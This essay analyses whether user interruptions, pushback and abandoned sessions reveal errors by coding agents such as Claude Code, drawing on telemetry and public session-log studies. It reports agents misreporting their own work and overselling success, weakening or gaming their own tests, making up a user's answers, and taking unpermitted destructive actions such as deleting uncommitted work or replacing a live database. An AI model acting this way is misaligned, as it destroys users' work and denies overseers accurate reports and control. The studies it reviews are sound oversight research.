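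The interruption rate per action could even be falling. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a novice's prompt typically set off about five actions and an expert's about 12. If those figures applied to users with 10 and 750 sessions, interruptions would fall from 1 per 100 actions to 0.75. This is only an illustration, because that study's ratings describe knowledge of the task, not time spent with the tool. But a company that tracks interruptions should count them per action or per minute as well as per turn.

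The users with the most sessions are also clearly unusual. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, and published in mid-February, so anyone with 750 sessions had reached that number within five months, averaging about five a day. In Liu and colleagues' data, the median Copilot user had two sessions in a week, and nine in ten had no more than eight. At eight a week, 750 sessions would take almost two years, although the two products may count sessions differently.

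Experienced users may have interrupted often from the start. If 80% of newcomers interrupt 4% of turns and soon leave, while the other 20% interrupt 9% and stay, the average rises from 5% to 9% although nobody's behaviour has changed. Comparing the same people early and late avoids this survivorship bias. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) did so for people who review code that agents submit to shared projects. As individual reviewers gained experience, they approved more and requested fewer changes, which is the opposite direction from the rise in interruptions. Anthropic could run the same comparison on interruptions.

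Survey evidence is mixed on whether people make up for automatic approval by watching more closely. Of the 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. But developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often in 48 of 77 comparisons, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. The same could be true of a user who eventually turns the prompts off.

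The interruption data show that many heavy users still watch the agent at least some of the time, but not that they catch a larger share of its errors, because nobody has counted the errors they let pass. The curve also comes from an older version of the product. In February, new users had to approve actions by default, whereas most now start in auto mode, which Anthropic made the default in August.

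### Why users interrupt

For the same February study, Anthropic had Claude read a sample of 500,000 interruptions and group them by reason. The last column of the table below is a judgement based on the group descriptions.

| Reason for the interruption | Share | Agent error? |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Sometimes |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | Sometimes |
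| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | No |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing or committing | 7% | No |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% | No |
| Reasons Anthropic doesn't list | 32% | Unknown |

At least 19% of interruptions therefore have nothing to do with error, so their precision as a sign of error is at most 81%. It is probably well below that, because the largest group combines corrections of the agent's mistakes with facts that the user forgot to mention, and a slow agent may just be running a long test suite. If half of the largest group involved a mistake and no other interruptions did, precision would be 16%.

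It must be lower still for consequential errors, because none of the listed groups is about stopping a dangerous action. Such cases may be among the unlisted reasons or inside the "corrections" group, but they aren't common enough to form a leading group.

Anthropic doesn't break down the reasons for interruptions by experience, so it's unclear how much of the rise from 5% to 9% of turns comes from users supplying context or corrections. If the mix of reasons is the same for newer and experienced users, these interruptions rose from 1.6% of turns to 2.9%. But if experienced users interrupt more mainly because they are more impatient, or more often want to finish the job themselves, these interruptions may not have increased.

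Developers describe their interventions differently when asked directly. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% said they intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, 54% because it has chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it has changed more than they requested. Fewer cited files the agent shouldn't touch (35%) or a risky or destructive command (34%).

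These percentages are shares of developers, while Anthropic's are shares of interruptions. A developer who stopped one destructive command last year counts the same toward the 34% as one who does so every week. Many developers have stepped in to prevent damage, but such cases could still be a tiny share of all interruptions, so the two sets of figures are compatible. People may also remember catching one mistake better than several interruptions they made out of boredom.

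### What users can see while the agent works

Many users watch the agent only some of the time and struggle to follow what it is doing. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents daily, some for coding and some for other work. Ten said they often watch a run to catch errors or wrong assumptions, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But eleven also switch to other work while they wait, and most found the running log of the agent's reasoning and actions hard to read. One often missed the end of a run despite watching for it.

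Users supervise coding agents less during longer turns. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, based on Claude Code telemetry from the analytics company's customers, classes a turn as having low supervision if the user is active for no more than 30% of it. By this measure, 9% of ordinary turns and 83% of the longest 0.1% had low supervision. The measure counts keyboard activity, so it misses users who are reading. The telemetry also doesn't show whether a user interrupted a run or just gave the agent more context.

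The agent's own questions also affect how often users interrupt it. Anthropic reports that Claude asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. In the public sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, however, users interrupted slightly more often than Claude asked. Interruptions may fall when a new model asks more questions, whether or not those questions are useful, so an analyst should track both interruptions and questions.

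### Fewer interventions at Anthropic

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on employees' most difficult tasks doubled. This is one of the few public cases in which a user signal and a measure of the agent's performance changed together over time, as they would have to for the signal to warn of a decline in the whole product. Anthropic gives only the start and end values, so it is unclear which changed first.

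The figures also describe different sets of sessions. The success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while interventions are averaged over sessions in general, so easy tasks could account for most of the drop in interventions.

"Intervention" here must also cover more than interruptions. If employees interrupted 5% to 9% of turns, as the public did, a session would need 60 to 108 turns to reach 5.4 interruptions, but a typical session in the later study of 400,000 sessions had about four turns. The count probably includes ordinary follow-up messages. If so, part of the fall in interventions may mean only that employees gave the agent bigger jobs with each message.

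Claude judged whether each task had succeeded. If it treated complaints in the transcript as a sign of failure, a drop in complaints would raise the measured success rate even if the code was no better.

Other companies may not see the same trend. Anthropic's employees can ask the people who built the tool for help, and they have a reason to want it to work. They also gained five months of experience while the models were improving, and the two effects can't be separated without separate figures for new employees. Other companies may also keep adding beginners. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and growth like that can change a company-wide average even if neither the agent nor any individual user changes.

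### Tenure with a tool and knowledge of the task

Someone with 750 sessions knows Claude Code well but may not recognise a wrong tax calculation. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with planted defects, programming skill was associated with finding silent defects, but experience with agent tools was not.

Feedback on three tasks may teach users more about errors than hundreds of sessions without it. Halfway through that experiment, participants saw which of their first three solutions had failed. They resolved 28% of the silent defects before this and 51% afterwards. They ran extra checks about as often as before, but more of the checks revealed the defect, and participants were better at recognising it when a check did. Some of the gain may have come from suspicion, since one participant reported expecting a trap after seeing the results.

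Anthropic tried to measure knowledge of the task directly in its June 2026 study, which covers sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating is specific to the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about Rust counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce.

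Claude based the rating on how precisely users framed their instructions, what they asked it to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or be corrected by it. The last criterion makes users who correct the agent more likely to be rated as experts, so these data can't be used to show that experts correct the agent more often. An expert who says little and repairs the code by hand may be rated too low.

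The study's results for success and failure look like this:

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success, troubled sessions | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned, troubled sessions | 19% | 5–7% |

"Verified success" means Claude judged the session successful and found at least one solid piece of evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's confirmation. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and separated software professionals from other users. Differences in the tasks experts choose are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

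The adjustments can't remove a second circularity. A user who asks Claude to run the tests is more likely to be rated an expert, and her transcript is also more likely to contain passing tests. This could inflate the gap in verified success even if novices' code were just as good. The gap in partial success, which requires no such evidence, is smaller in relative terms but still substantial. Most of the gain comes between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to provide most of the benefit.

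Both measures miss errors that nobody noticed. The invoice developer's session would probably have counted as a verified success despite the doubled tax, because it had passing tests and a commit. Unnoticed errors may also explain why a software background seems to matter so little in the study. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. A user who can't read the code is less likely to notice a silent defect, and if she doesn't mention it, Claude has little evidence for marking the session down. The small gap in success is therefore consistent with the large gap in defect detection that Dissanayake and colleagues found.

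### Abandoned sessions as a signal

In this study, a session "hits trouble" if the transcript contains clear evidence of a problem, such as an error, a failed test, repeated attempts or an unhappy user. A troubled session counts as abandoned if it produced no lines of code and Claude classified it as failed. By this definition, novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

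As an indicator of trouble, abandonment thus has a sensitivity of 19% for novices and about 6% for others. Its precision can't be calculated from these figures because the definition of abandonment already requires trouble. Counting all sessions that end without code would also include users who asked a question, got an answer and left.

The definition also excludes failures that leave code behind, which may be more dangerous because the code can do harm later if it stays in the project. An abandoned session is less likely to leave a faulty feature behind, although the agent may still have deleted something or changed a live system before the user gave up. Novices failed to reach even partial success in 40% of their troubled sessions, and more than half of those failures (21 of the 40 percentage points) produced code. Among users rated intermediate or higher, the failure rate was about 20%,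 and roughly two thirds to three quarters of the failures produced code.

Some users leave a session for reasons the agent didn't cause. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 39% of developers reported hitting usage limits before finishing a task, and 37% said they often restart sessions that have become too long or confused. A restart is recorded as a failed session followed by a new one, even if the user gets what they wanted soon afterward.

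### The same reaction from a novice and an expert

A user's silence is weak evidence that an agent's work is sound, especially when the user is a novice. Suppose 10% of an agent's finished tasks contain a silent defect, and users complain about every defect they find and about 2% of sound work. At the detection rates from the small groups in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, a beginner's silence lowers the chance of a defect only to 8.6%. An advanced programmer's silence lowers it to 4.6%, still almost half the original risk. Experienced users seem to recognize this problem. In a survey of 21 of them for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how much freedom a coding agent has, 13 named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern.

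Little activity in a log doesn't necessarily mean the user was inattentive, either. Participants spent 62% of the time without typing in tasks where they resolved the silent defect, compared with 43% in tasks where they missed it. Experts who aren't typing may be reading, while novices may be inactive because they can't judge the work at all, like the participant without a technical background who told Pu and colleagues, "I basically trust it." Novices also make changes that nobody records. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of software engineering students, required them to report an intervention only if they had rated the AI's output as flawed, and warns that a missing report doesn't mean the student left the output alone.

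An interruption from an expert is probably more likely to indicate a real mistake, because experts can tell a wrong approach from an unfamiliar one. No public data confirm this, and experts also have more reasons to interrupt when nothing is wrong, since they can often finish the work themselves. A novice may stop the agent because a normal step looks alarming or takes too long. The user's next action helps to separate these cases. If the user corrects the agent, the interruption is worth examining regardless of their expertise. If they ask what the agent was doing, they may only have been confused, and if they commit the agent's work unchanged, they were probably satisfied with it.

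When a novice abandons a session, most likely the agent got stuck and she didn't know how to redirect it. The original cause may have been a vague request as much as an agent error, since users are rated as novices partly because their instructions are imprecise. Experts rescue most troubled sessions, so when an expert gives up, the agent may have hit a problem that better instructions couldn't solve. She may also have decided that typing the code was quicker. 38% of the surveyed developers work without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than the task itself. Before counting an abandoned session as an agent failure, an analyst should check whether the user returned to the task in a new session and whether she soon committed her own version of the code.

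## Public session logs: what users object to and how serious it is

Public transcripts include what users wrote to the agent, which telemetry usually leaves out, so researchers can see what users object to and judge how serious the problem was. Baumann and colleagues at Stanford University regularly update SWE-chat, a collection of these transcripts. Its September 2026 version has almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users in 707 repositories, with more than 229,000 user messages.

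### How a session gets into SWE-chat

SWE-chat collects sessions from public GitHub repositories, so it includes no private company code. The developers use Entire.io's logging tool, which copies each session's transcript to a separate branch of their repository. The researchers find these repositories through GitHub's search and download the transcripts. About 69% of the sessions come from Claude Code. About 16% come from Entire.io's own repository, so one company that builds tools for agent users has a large influence on the results.

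Some of the agents' worst sessions are probably missing too. If a developer throws away everything the agent did, she commits nothing, and the transcript never reaches the public repository. The success ratings in Baumann and colleagues' study run from 0 to 100 and average 73.2. They estimate that the true average would be 58.6 if 20% of all sessions were missing for this reason and would have scored zero.

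### How a language model labels pushback

A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, sorts user messages into corrections, rejections, failure reports and messages without pushback. It processes each message along with the conversation before it. Under its instructions, a change of mind is a correction, so "on second thought, skip the tests" counts as pushback even if the agent did exactly what the user had asked. The model is also instructed to lean toward pushback in unclear cases when the message contains words such as "wrong" or "broken".

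Two researchers labelled messages independently and agreed 94% of the time on whether a message was pushback. The model matched their final labels on 79 of 100 messages. GPT-5.4 matched on 83, but labelling the whole dataset with it would have cost much more.

The model labeled 45.7% of turns as pushback, but its accuracy is only 79%. If 21% of its labels here are wrong, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25%, if every error is a false alarm, to about 67%, if every error is a missed objection. If the model mislabels pushback and other messages at the same rate, the true rate is about 43%.

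### Objections in half of all turns, success in most sessions

In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%, for a combined rate of 50.2%. Baumann and colleagues reported a combined rate of 44% in an earlier version with about 6,000 sessions. Within the September version, the rates stayed fairly level from January to September, so the increase between versions probably comes more from the added repositories than from worse agents.

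Some interruptions are users rejecting a plan. In about one interrupted turn in seven, the agent's last step was to present a finished plan, although presenting a plan accounts for only 0.1% of all the agents' tool calls. Other interruptions follow an obvious mistake. One user asked for a change to a README file, but the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and sent the same request again, word for word.

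Most sessions still seem to have gone well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each one for success, and 87.5% scored 50 or more. Human ratings were similar, with 88 of 100 sessions averaging at least 50. But a score of 50 is a modest standard, since the rating guide gives 50 to 69 points to sessions where a significant part of the work is unfinished or the solution has a known defect.

Under the guide, the model should lower a session's rating when the user had to correct the agent, so the rating isn't an independent record of errors either. This should make objections and low ratings occur together, which makes the gap between them more surprising.

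Part of the gap comes from comparing turns with sessions. Suppose a user sends five messages, and each one after the first independently has a 45.7% chance of being pushback. Then 91% of such sessions contain at least one objection. If 12.5% of sessions fail, at most 14% of the sessions with an objection are failures. Real objections cluster in some sessions, so fewer than 91% probably contain one, but an objection is still a weak predictor of how the session will end.

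Users resolve many problems by objecting to them. The agent does something the user doesn't want, she corrects it, and the work continues. Pushback in such a session measures how much steering the agent needed. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark that replays recorded sessions with a simulated user, therefore reports user corrections separately from whether the finished work is correct. In their own replays, Kim and colleagues found that when the opening request was detailed, the models they tested met similar numbers of the user's goals, but the GPT models needed fewer messages to do so.

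Other researchers use pushback itself as a score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Software Engineering*, a page in a database of AI measurements, counts an agent's answer in SWE-chat as accepted unless the next message pushes back. By this rule, an unnoticed error counts as accepted work, and a user's change of mind counts against the agent.

Pushback also varies with the kind of work. Users pushed back on 74% of messages about user interface design, perhaps because they can see every detail of the result and have opinions about it. A company whose developers moved from databases to web design could therefore see objections rise with no change in the agent. The pushback rate was about 46% whether the agent wrote nearly all the committed code or only part of it, although sessions where it wrote nearly all the code introduced more security flaws per line.

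The ratings cannot show whether interruptions indicate failure, because the interruptions themselves helped cause some of the low ratings. When the researchers read the 50 lowest-rated sessions, they often found that the user had interrupted and ended the session before the agent could deliver anything.

### From complaints to 16,118 episodes

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, the May 2026 study by Ningzhi Tang and colleagues, counts episodes in which the agent departs from what the developer asked for or meant and the developer visibly objects or corrects it. This is a narrower category than pushback. The study's 20,574 sessions come from 1,639 repositories and date from September 2024 to April 2026. An early version of SWE-chat supplied 5,785 of them, and the rest come from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories as text files in the project. About 60% took place in code editors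 such as Cursor, and the others on the command line.

GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because a complaint in the eighth turn may make sense only given an instruction in the third. It wrote 29,896 records, each describing an episode that had held up the developer's work, with supporting quotations from the conversation.

In a second pass, GPT-5.4 checked whether the quotations supported each record and discarded 46% of the records. Many of the discarded records contained criticism of the agent that came from the first pass, not the developer. Others relied on something outside the log, such as an assumption that an agent never edited a file because the chat showed no edit, although many tools display edits elsewhere.

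Two experts checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% of them valid. They also read 30 sessions to see how many valid episodes the process had missed, and rated its coverage 1.77 out of 2 on average.

The results suggest that most pushback does not mark a separate breakdown. In the command-line sessions, Tang and colleagues found about 5 breakdowns per 100 user turns. Most of those sessions came from the early SWE-chat, where the pushback classifier had flagged 41 of every 100 turns, or about eight for each breakdown. Some of the extra flagged turns are repeated complaints about the same breakdown, and others are changes of mind, minor refinements or labelling mistakes.

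### Seven kinds of complaint

Tang and colleagues sorted the episodes into seven forms. The percentages add up to more than 100 because about 30% of episodes have more than one label.

| What the agent did | Example | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration workflow | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | Built infinite scrolling when asked for pagination | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
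| Misreported its own work | Declared all ten tasks complete when a database column was missing | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | Added a test that expected the wrong year | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | Blamed outdated settings for errors in the current code | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than asked | Changed a presentation's format when asked why one slide was in landscape | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
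| Ran a malformed command | Used syntax that the developer's shell did not accept | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

The largest group of complaints is more about agents not following instructions than about faulty code. Developers can notice a broken instruction without testing anything because they know what they asked for. Faulty code is harder to notice, and developers often fix it without commenting, so the table ranks complaints rather than the agents' actual errors.

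Some episodes are not clearly the agent's fault. GPT-5.4 attributed 15% of all episodes to a request that was ambiguous or left something out, and could not determine the cause of another 27%. Among episodes in which the agent misread what the developer wanted, it attributed 44% to such requests.

The ranking is different in *The Verification Horizon*, which covers a company's engineers and uses different categories. Execution errors accounted for 56.6% of the reasons for negative feedback in the company's data, and misunderstandings for 21.1%. The categories in the table closest to execution errors, faulty code and malformed commands, together cover at most 21% of episodes. The company's engineers may have complained more about code that didn't work, but the Qwen Team also had no separate category for broken instructions, so it must have counted those complaints under other categories.

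Meta's data suggest that users rarely mention some common problems. In the ordinary agent runs that Nanda and colleagues searched, tool misuse was almost as common as failure to follow instructions. In the table, failures to follow instructions outnumber malformed commands by 13 to 1. The two studies define their categories differently, but another plausible reason for the contrast is that a failed command usually produces an error message the agent can read, so the agent can often fix the problem before the user complains.

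### How much damage the episodes did

In 90.50% of the episodes, the only harm to the developer was wasted effort or lost trust. Another 8.44% involved damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, involved damage that was hard to reverse. In the remaining 1%, GPT-5.4 labeled the harm as either absent or unclear.

In these 11 episodes, agents mostly did things they had no permission to do. For example, they finalised a release without confirmation, or rewrote a project's Git history and deleted uncommitted work. In one case, a developer wanted to let users log in without a password. The agent's configuration change replaced the live database of user accounts, which the developer said destroyed existing user data. A later change would have deleted the accounts again, but the developer saw this in an error message and told the agent to stop.

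Complaints in chat therefore have very low precision as a sign of consequential errors. If only hard-to-reverse damage counts, about one episode in 1,500 qualifies. Also counting easily undone damage that reached outside the project, such as a faulty deployment, would raise the total to about 49 episodes, or 0.3%.

The complaints may still have been important despite these low shares, because an episode in which an objection prevented damage counts as wasting only effort. Tang and colleagues make a similar point about oversight. Of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, 91% ended with the agent fixing the problem after the developer objected, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in only 3%. But these are just 9% of all episodes, and in the others the transcript doesn't show whether anyone fixed the problem.

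The severity labels are also the least reliable part of the study. GPT-5.4 matched the experts' labels in only 64% of 100 test episodes, and the experts had initially agreed with each other on 71%. GPT-5.4 labeled about 90% of all episodes as only wasting effort or reducing trust. If it did the same in the test sample, the experts must have labeled at least 26 of those 90 episodes differently. They may have seen real damage, no harm at all or too little evidence to decide, so the true share could be well below 90% even if the damage was no worse than GPT-5.4's labels suggest.

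The count of 11 episodes is especially uncertain. A random sample of 100 would probably contain no episode with damage that was hard to reverse, so the test provides almost no evidence of how well GPT-5.4 identifies such cases. Tang and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.8 to run the whole analysis on 500 sessions. The two models' labels differed mainly on whether an episode had only wasted effort or had done reversible damage. Both models labelled less than 2% of episodes as having damage that was hard to reverse, but 2% of the full set would be about 320 episodes instead of 11.

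Neither model had data on what happened after the conversation ended, so if a developer complains about a bug, accepts the fix and ships code that fails a week later, the episode still counts as lost effort.

### Whether one bad session predicts the next

After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. This is one of the few public results on whether objections predict anything later. The difference is large, but it could arise even if a complaint contained no warning about the next session.

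Suppose half of all sessions take place in difficult repositories, where 62% of sessions contain an episode, and half in easy ones, where 20% do. Within each repository, sessions are independent of each other. A session with an episode probably comes from a difficult repository, so the next session in that repository has a 52% chance of containing one. A session without an episode more often comes from an easy repository, so the chance for the next session is 34%. This example reproduces the published result almost exactly, even though no session affects the next.

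"Difficult" can describe the developer as well as the code. Some people complain more readily than others, and some hold longer sessions, which give the agent more chances to go wrong. A fixed feature of the environment can also make complaints recur. Of all the forms, malformed commands persisted most strongly from one session to the next. Among neighbouring sessions that both had episodes, this complaint was about four times as common as usual if the previous session had also contained it. A developer whose shell rejects the agent's usual syntax will keep seeing the same failure until someone changes the setup.

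To tell whether a complaint warns of further episodes or just reflects a difficult project, an analyst could compare each repository with its own usual rate. If 62% of a project's sessions usually contain an episode, a complaint is a warning only if the risk in the next session rises above 62%. Tang and colleagues used one visible objection to predict another, so their result doesn't show that failed tests, outages or security flaws become more likely after a complaint. To test that, the analyst would need to measure those outcomes directly.

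The pattern could still help a team decide where to focus its reviews, since a difficult project deserves more review whatever makes it difficult. The gain would be modest, though. If the share of sessions with an episode is stable, the two percentages imply that it is about 41%. A team that reviewed every session following one with an episode would therefore review 41% of all sessions and find 52% of those with an episode, compared with 41% if it chose the same number of sessions at random.

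### Editors and the command line

Developers objected more often in editors, with about 13 episodes per 100 user turns compared with 5 on the command line. Editor sessions were also shorter, with a median of three user turns instead of five. Tang and colleagues link the difference to developers going back and forth with the agent over small changes in an editor, but tending to hand over larger jobs on the command line.

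Damage reached further on the command line than in editors. When an episode damaged something, the harm stayed within the code at hand in 84% of cases in editors and 59% on the command line. It affected systems outside the project, such as a live website, in 1.6% of cases in editors and 7.8% on the command line. The published percentages imply about 15 such episodes in editors and 34 on the command line, or about 2 and 3 per 10,000 user turns at the rates above. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the command line could have at least as much of this damage per turn, which is the hardest kind to contain, despite having fewer than half as many complaints.

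Complaints about faulty code were much less common on the command line (8.5% of episodes) than in editors (22.9%). Command-line agents may have written better code, or their users may have read less of it, since an editor shows each change next to the developer's own work while a terminal shows mostly a running log. The transcripts record only complaints, so they fit either explanation.

The two groups also used different agents for different tasks, and most of the command-line sessions were recent. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison using only SpecStory's data, which removes differences between the two logging tools, and the differences between command-line and editor sessions were in the same direction. Faulty code made up 11.7% of command-line episodes in that data, about half the share in editors. But the study can't show that a developer who moved from an editor to a terminal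 would complain about different things.

### Fewer complaints, but more about broken instructions

Episodes fell by about 12 per 100 user turns between February 2025 and April 2026, according to the fitted trend. Better agents could explain some of this drop, and a shift from editors to the command line could explain much of it. Command-line sessions have fewer episodes per turn, and they became more common later in the period. A complete shift to the command line would lower the rate by 8 per 100 turns even if the rates within both groups stayed the same.

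The content of the complaints also changed. Agents breaking instructions and falsely reporting success made up a growing share of episodes, while the shares for faulty code, misdiagnosed projects and unrequested work shrank. Only the growth in broken instructions was statistically clear both in editors and on the command line. Because the total was falling, that growth in share doesn't mean that agents broke instructions more often.

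Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code more than obedience or honest reporting, because tests can check code automatically. Changes in how users work could produce the same trend. If developers read less of the code as they come to trust the agent, they will find fewer bugs but still notice when the agent ignores an instruction.

Pushback in SWE-chat's later data stayed roughly level from January to September 2026, with no similar decline. Over those months, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50%. Agents may have improved while users gave them more to do, which could have kept the pushback rate level.

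## Public session logs: errors that pass without objection

Complaints in a transcript show which errors users caught. To find the errors they let through, researchers need a method that doesn't depend on the user, such as scanning committed code for security flaws or having language models review sessions in which nobody complained.

### More code kept, more flaws found

Baumann and colleagues divided the sessions in SWE-chat, their public collection, by who wrote the committed code. In 41.1% of sessions, the agent wrote at least 99% of it, which they call vibe coding. In 33.9%, the user and the agent shared the writing, and in the rest, users wrote everything they committed.

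| | Shared sessions | Vibe coding |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with pushback | About 46% | About 46% |
| Share of all lines the agent wrote that reached the commit | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| The same, leaving out lines the agent replaced itself | 62.6% | 69.9% |
| New security findings per 1,000 added lines | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Security findings removed per 1,000 added lines | 0.08 | 0.08 |

To calculate the retention rates, the researchers replayed the agent's file edits in order, marked each line the agent had added, and checked which of those lines were in the commit. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, then replaces 10 of them, and the user commits 66. The agent has written 110 lines, so the first rate is 66 out of 110, or 60%. The second rate is 66%, because it counts only the 100 lines in the agent's final version. The researchers could match only 47.7% of sessions to commits clearly enough to calculate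 these rates.

Higher retention in vibe coding may reflect better code or, as with Cursor's Keep Rate, less checking. The group's definition probably also raises retention, because a session counts as shared instead of vibe coding if the user repairs more than 1% of the committed lines by hand. Careful users who fix code themselves therefore tend to end up in the shared group, even if the agent's code was equally good in both.

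The security findings come from Semgrep, a static analyser that checks code for risky patterns without running it. Baumann and colleagues ran it on each project before and after every commit and counted new findings in the files the commit had changed. Vibe coding added about one finding per 2,100 lines, shared sessions about one per 6,700, and users' own code about one per 8,300.

### What the scanner flags and what it misses

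Many findings are false alarms. *Memoir* (2026), which proposes a way to filter them out, cites studies in which more than half of the findings on real projects were false. Semgrep did especially badly in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026), a test on about 19,700 pieces of C and C++ code. It flagged 46.5% of the vulnerable pieces and 47.9% of those that developers had already repaired, so its findings did not help distinguish vulnerable code from repaired code. Semgrep uses different rules for other languages and may do better on them.

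Semgrep also misses real flaws. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) ran the free edition on four WordPress plugins with known vulnerabilities. Semgrep found none of those vulnerabilities but reported 19 other issues. Human reviewers can also disagree about whether a flaw is real. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of code repairs by agents, two reviewers classified 35 suspected flaws as real, partly real or false alarms, and agreed on 28.

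False alarms don't necessarily explain the gap between the two kinds of session. If half the findings are false in both, vibe coding still has about three times as many real ones per line. If both instead have 0.10 false alarms per 1,000 lines, the real rates are 0.37 for vibe coding and 0.05 for the other kind, which is an even larger ratio. The comparison is unreliable if vibe coders produce more of the kinds of file that set off false alarms, or fewer of the kinds the scanner can't read.

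That is a real possibility, because two rules account for 46% of all new findings. The more common one, at 33%, flags workflow files for GitHub's automation service that refer to an outside component by a version label, which the component's owner could later point at different code. This is a weakness, but it does harm only if the owner turns hostile or loses control of the account. The published breakdown by rule combines all sessions, so part of the gap may come from vibe coders setting up more new projects, which need such files.

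The line counts used as denominators also look odd. The rate across all commits is 0.13, barely above the 0.12 for users' own code. If the overall figure pools the three groups, vibe coding can account for at most about 6% of the added lines, even though it makes up 41% of sessions. The other commits must then be far larger on average. Some may contain imported libraries or generated files, which add thousands of lines and could lower the rate per line regardless of how careful the author was.

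The extra flaws are too rare to affect the pushback rate much, so the equal rates don't prove that users missed them. Sessions in SWE-chat average about 13 user messages. If each session commits 200 lines, vibe coding produces 0.06 more findings per session than shared work. Even if users complained about every one of these, the pushback rate would rise by only half a percentage point.

The commits are stronger evidence, because the flagged lines were in the code users committed, whatever they said during the session. But the findings cover only committed code, so they omit flaws that users spotted and had removed before the commit. They therefore can't give the sensitivity of pushback to security flaws.

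### When the agent overstates its success

A user who reads that all tests pass has little reason to object. Transluce, an AI research lab, looked for misleading reports of success in 8,600 coding sessions from SWE-chat and its own internal use. It counted a session as "overselling success" if it would lead a reasonable user to believe the work was materially better, more complete or better tested than the evidence in the transcript supported, whether or not the agent intended this.

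Claude Opus 5, a language model, judged the sessions by listing the agent's claims about its work and comparing each with the commands the agent had run and their output. It flagged a claim if the output contradicted it, or if the agent said it had verified something it had never checked. It did not flag a gap that the agent admitted, as in "I couldn't test the page in a browser", but it still flagged a false claim that the agent later corrected. Transluce tested the judge's instructions on 100 random sessions and a small set labelled by hand. A second model argued against every severe rating and could overturn it.

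Baumann and colleagues report that Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions and severe cases of agents weakening checks on their own work in 1.9%. "Severe" covers both serious consequences and flagrant conduct, so neither figure is a rate of consequential errors. In one severe case, the tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up the user's choices and committed them as decisions. The user was puzzled and complained, and the only damage was a documentation commit that was later reverted.

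That user objected, but the published rates don't separate sessions with and without an objection, so we can't tell from them how often overselling succeeds. Transluce also had trouble using user reactions as evidence. Its judges couldn't see the full codebase and sometimes had to rely on reactions alone, but some sessions ended early and some users retracted their complaints.

Retracted complaints make any count of pushback harder to interpret. If the invoice developer says the totals are wrong and then writes "never mind, you're right", she may have misread the page, or the agent may have talked her out of a correct objection. The transcript can look the same for a false alarm as for a missed error.

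The 1.8% also leaves out agents that accurately report the results of bad checks. When Zeng and colleagues tested agents on long chains of requests, one agent building a mail server reversed two arguments in a command to pass a test it had written, although this violated the written standard in its workspace. The agent could have truthfully reported that the test passed. In another run, the agent's type checker flagged 11 methods and the agent decided they were acceptable. The evidence was in the log, but a user would have had to read it and disagree with the agent's decision.

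### Failures without a visible reaction

Potts and Sudhof (2026), two researchers at Bigspin AI, tried to measure directly how many failures users don't mention. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, they studied 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. They call a failure visible if the user reacted to it, for example by correcting the answer, showing frustration or repeating the request. A failure is invisible if the answer was wrong, off target or inadequate and the user gave no sign of noticing.

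Reading 100,000 conversations by hand was impractical, so the study used language models in two stages. Three models first tagged each conversation for 63 possible signs, such as a factual error, a missed intention or a user's correction. Claude Opus 4.6 then read a short summary of the tags, but not the conversation itself, and decided whether there was a failure and whether it was visible.

| Type of failure | Conversations | Share of failures |
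|---|---|---|
| Invisible | 49,368 | 79% |
| Visible | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed (the user caught some problems and missed others) | 5,557 | 9% |

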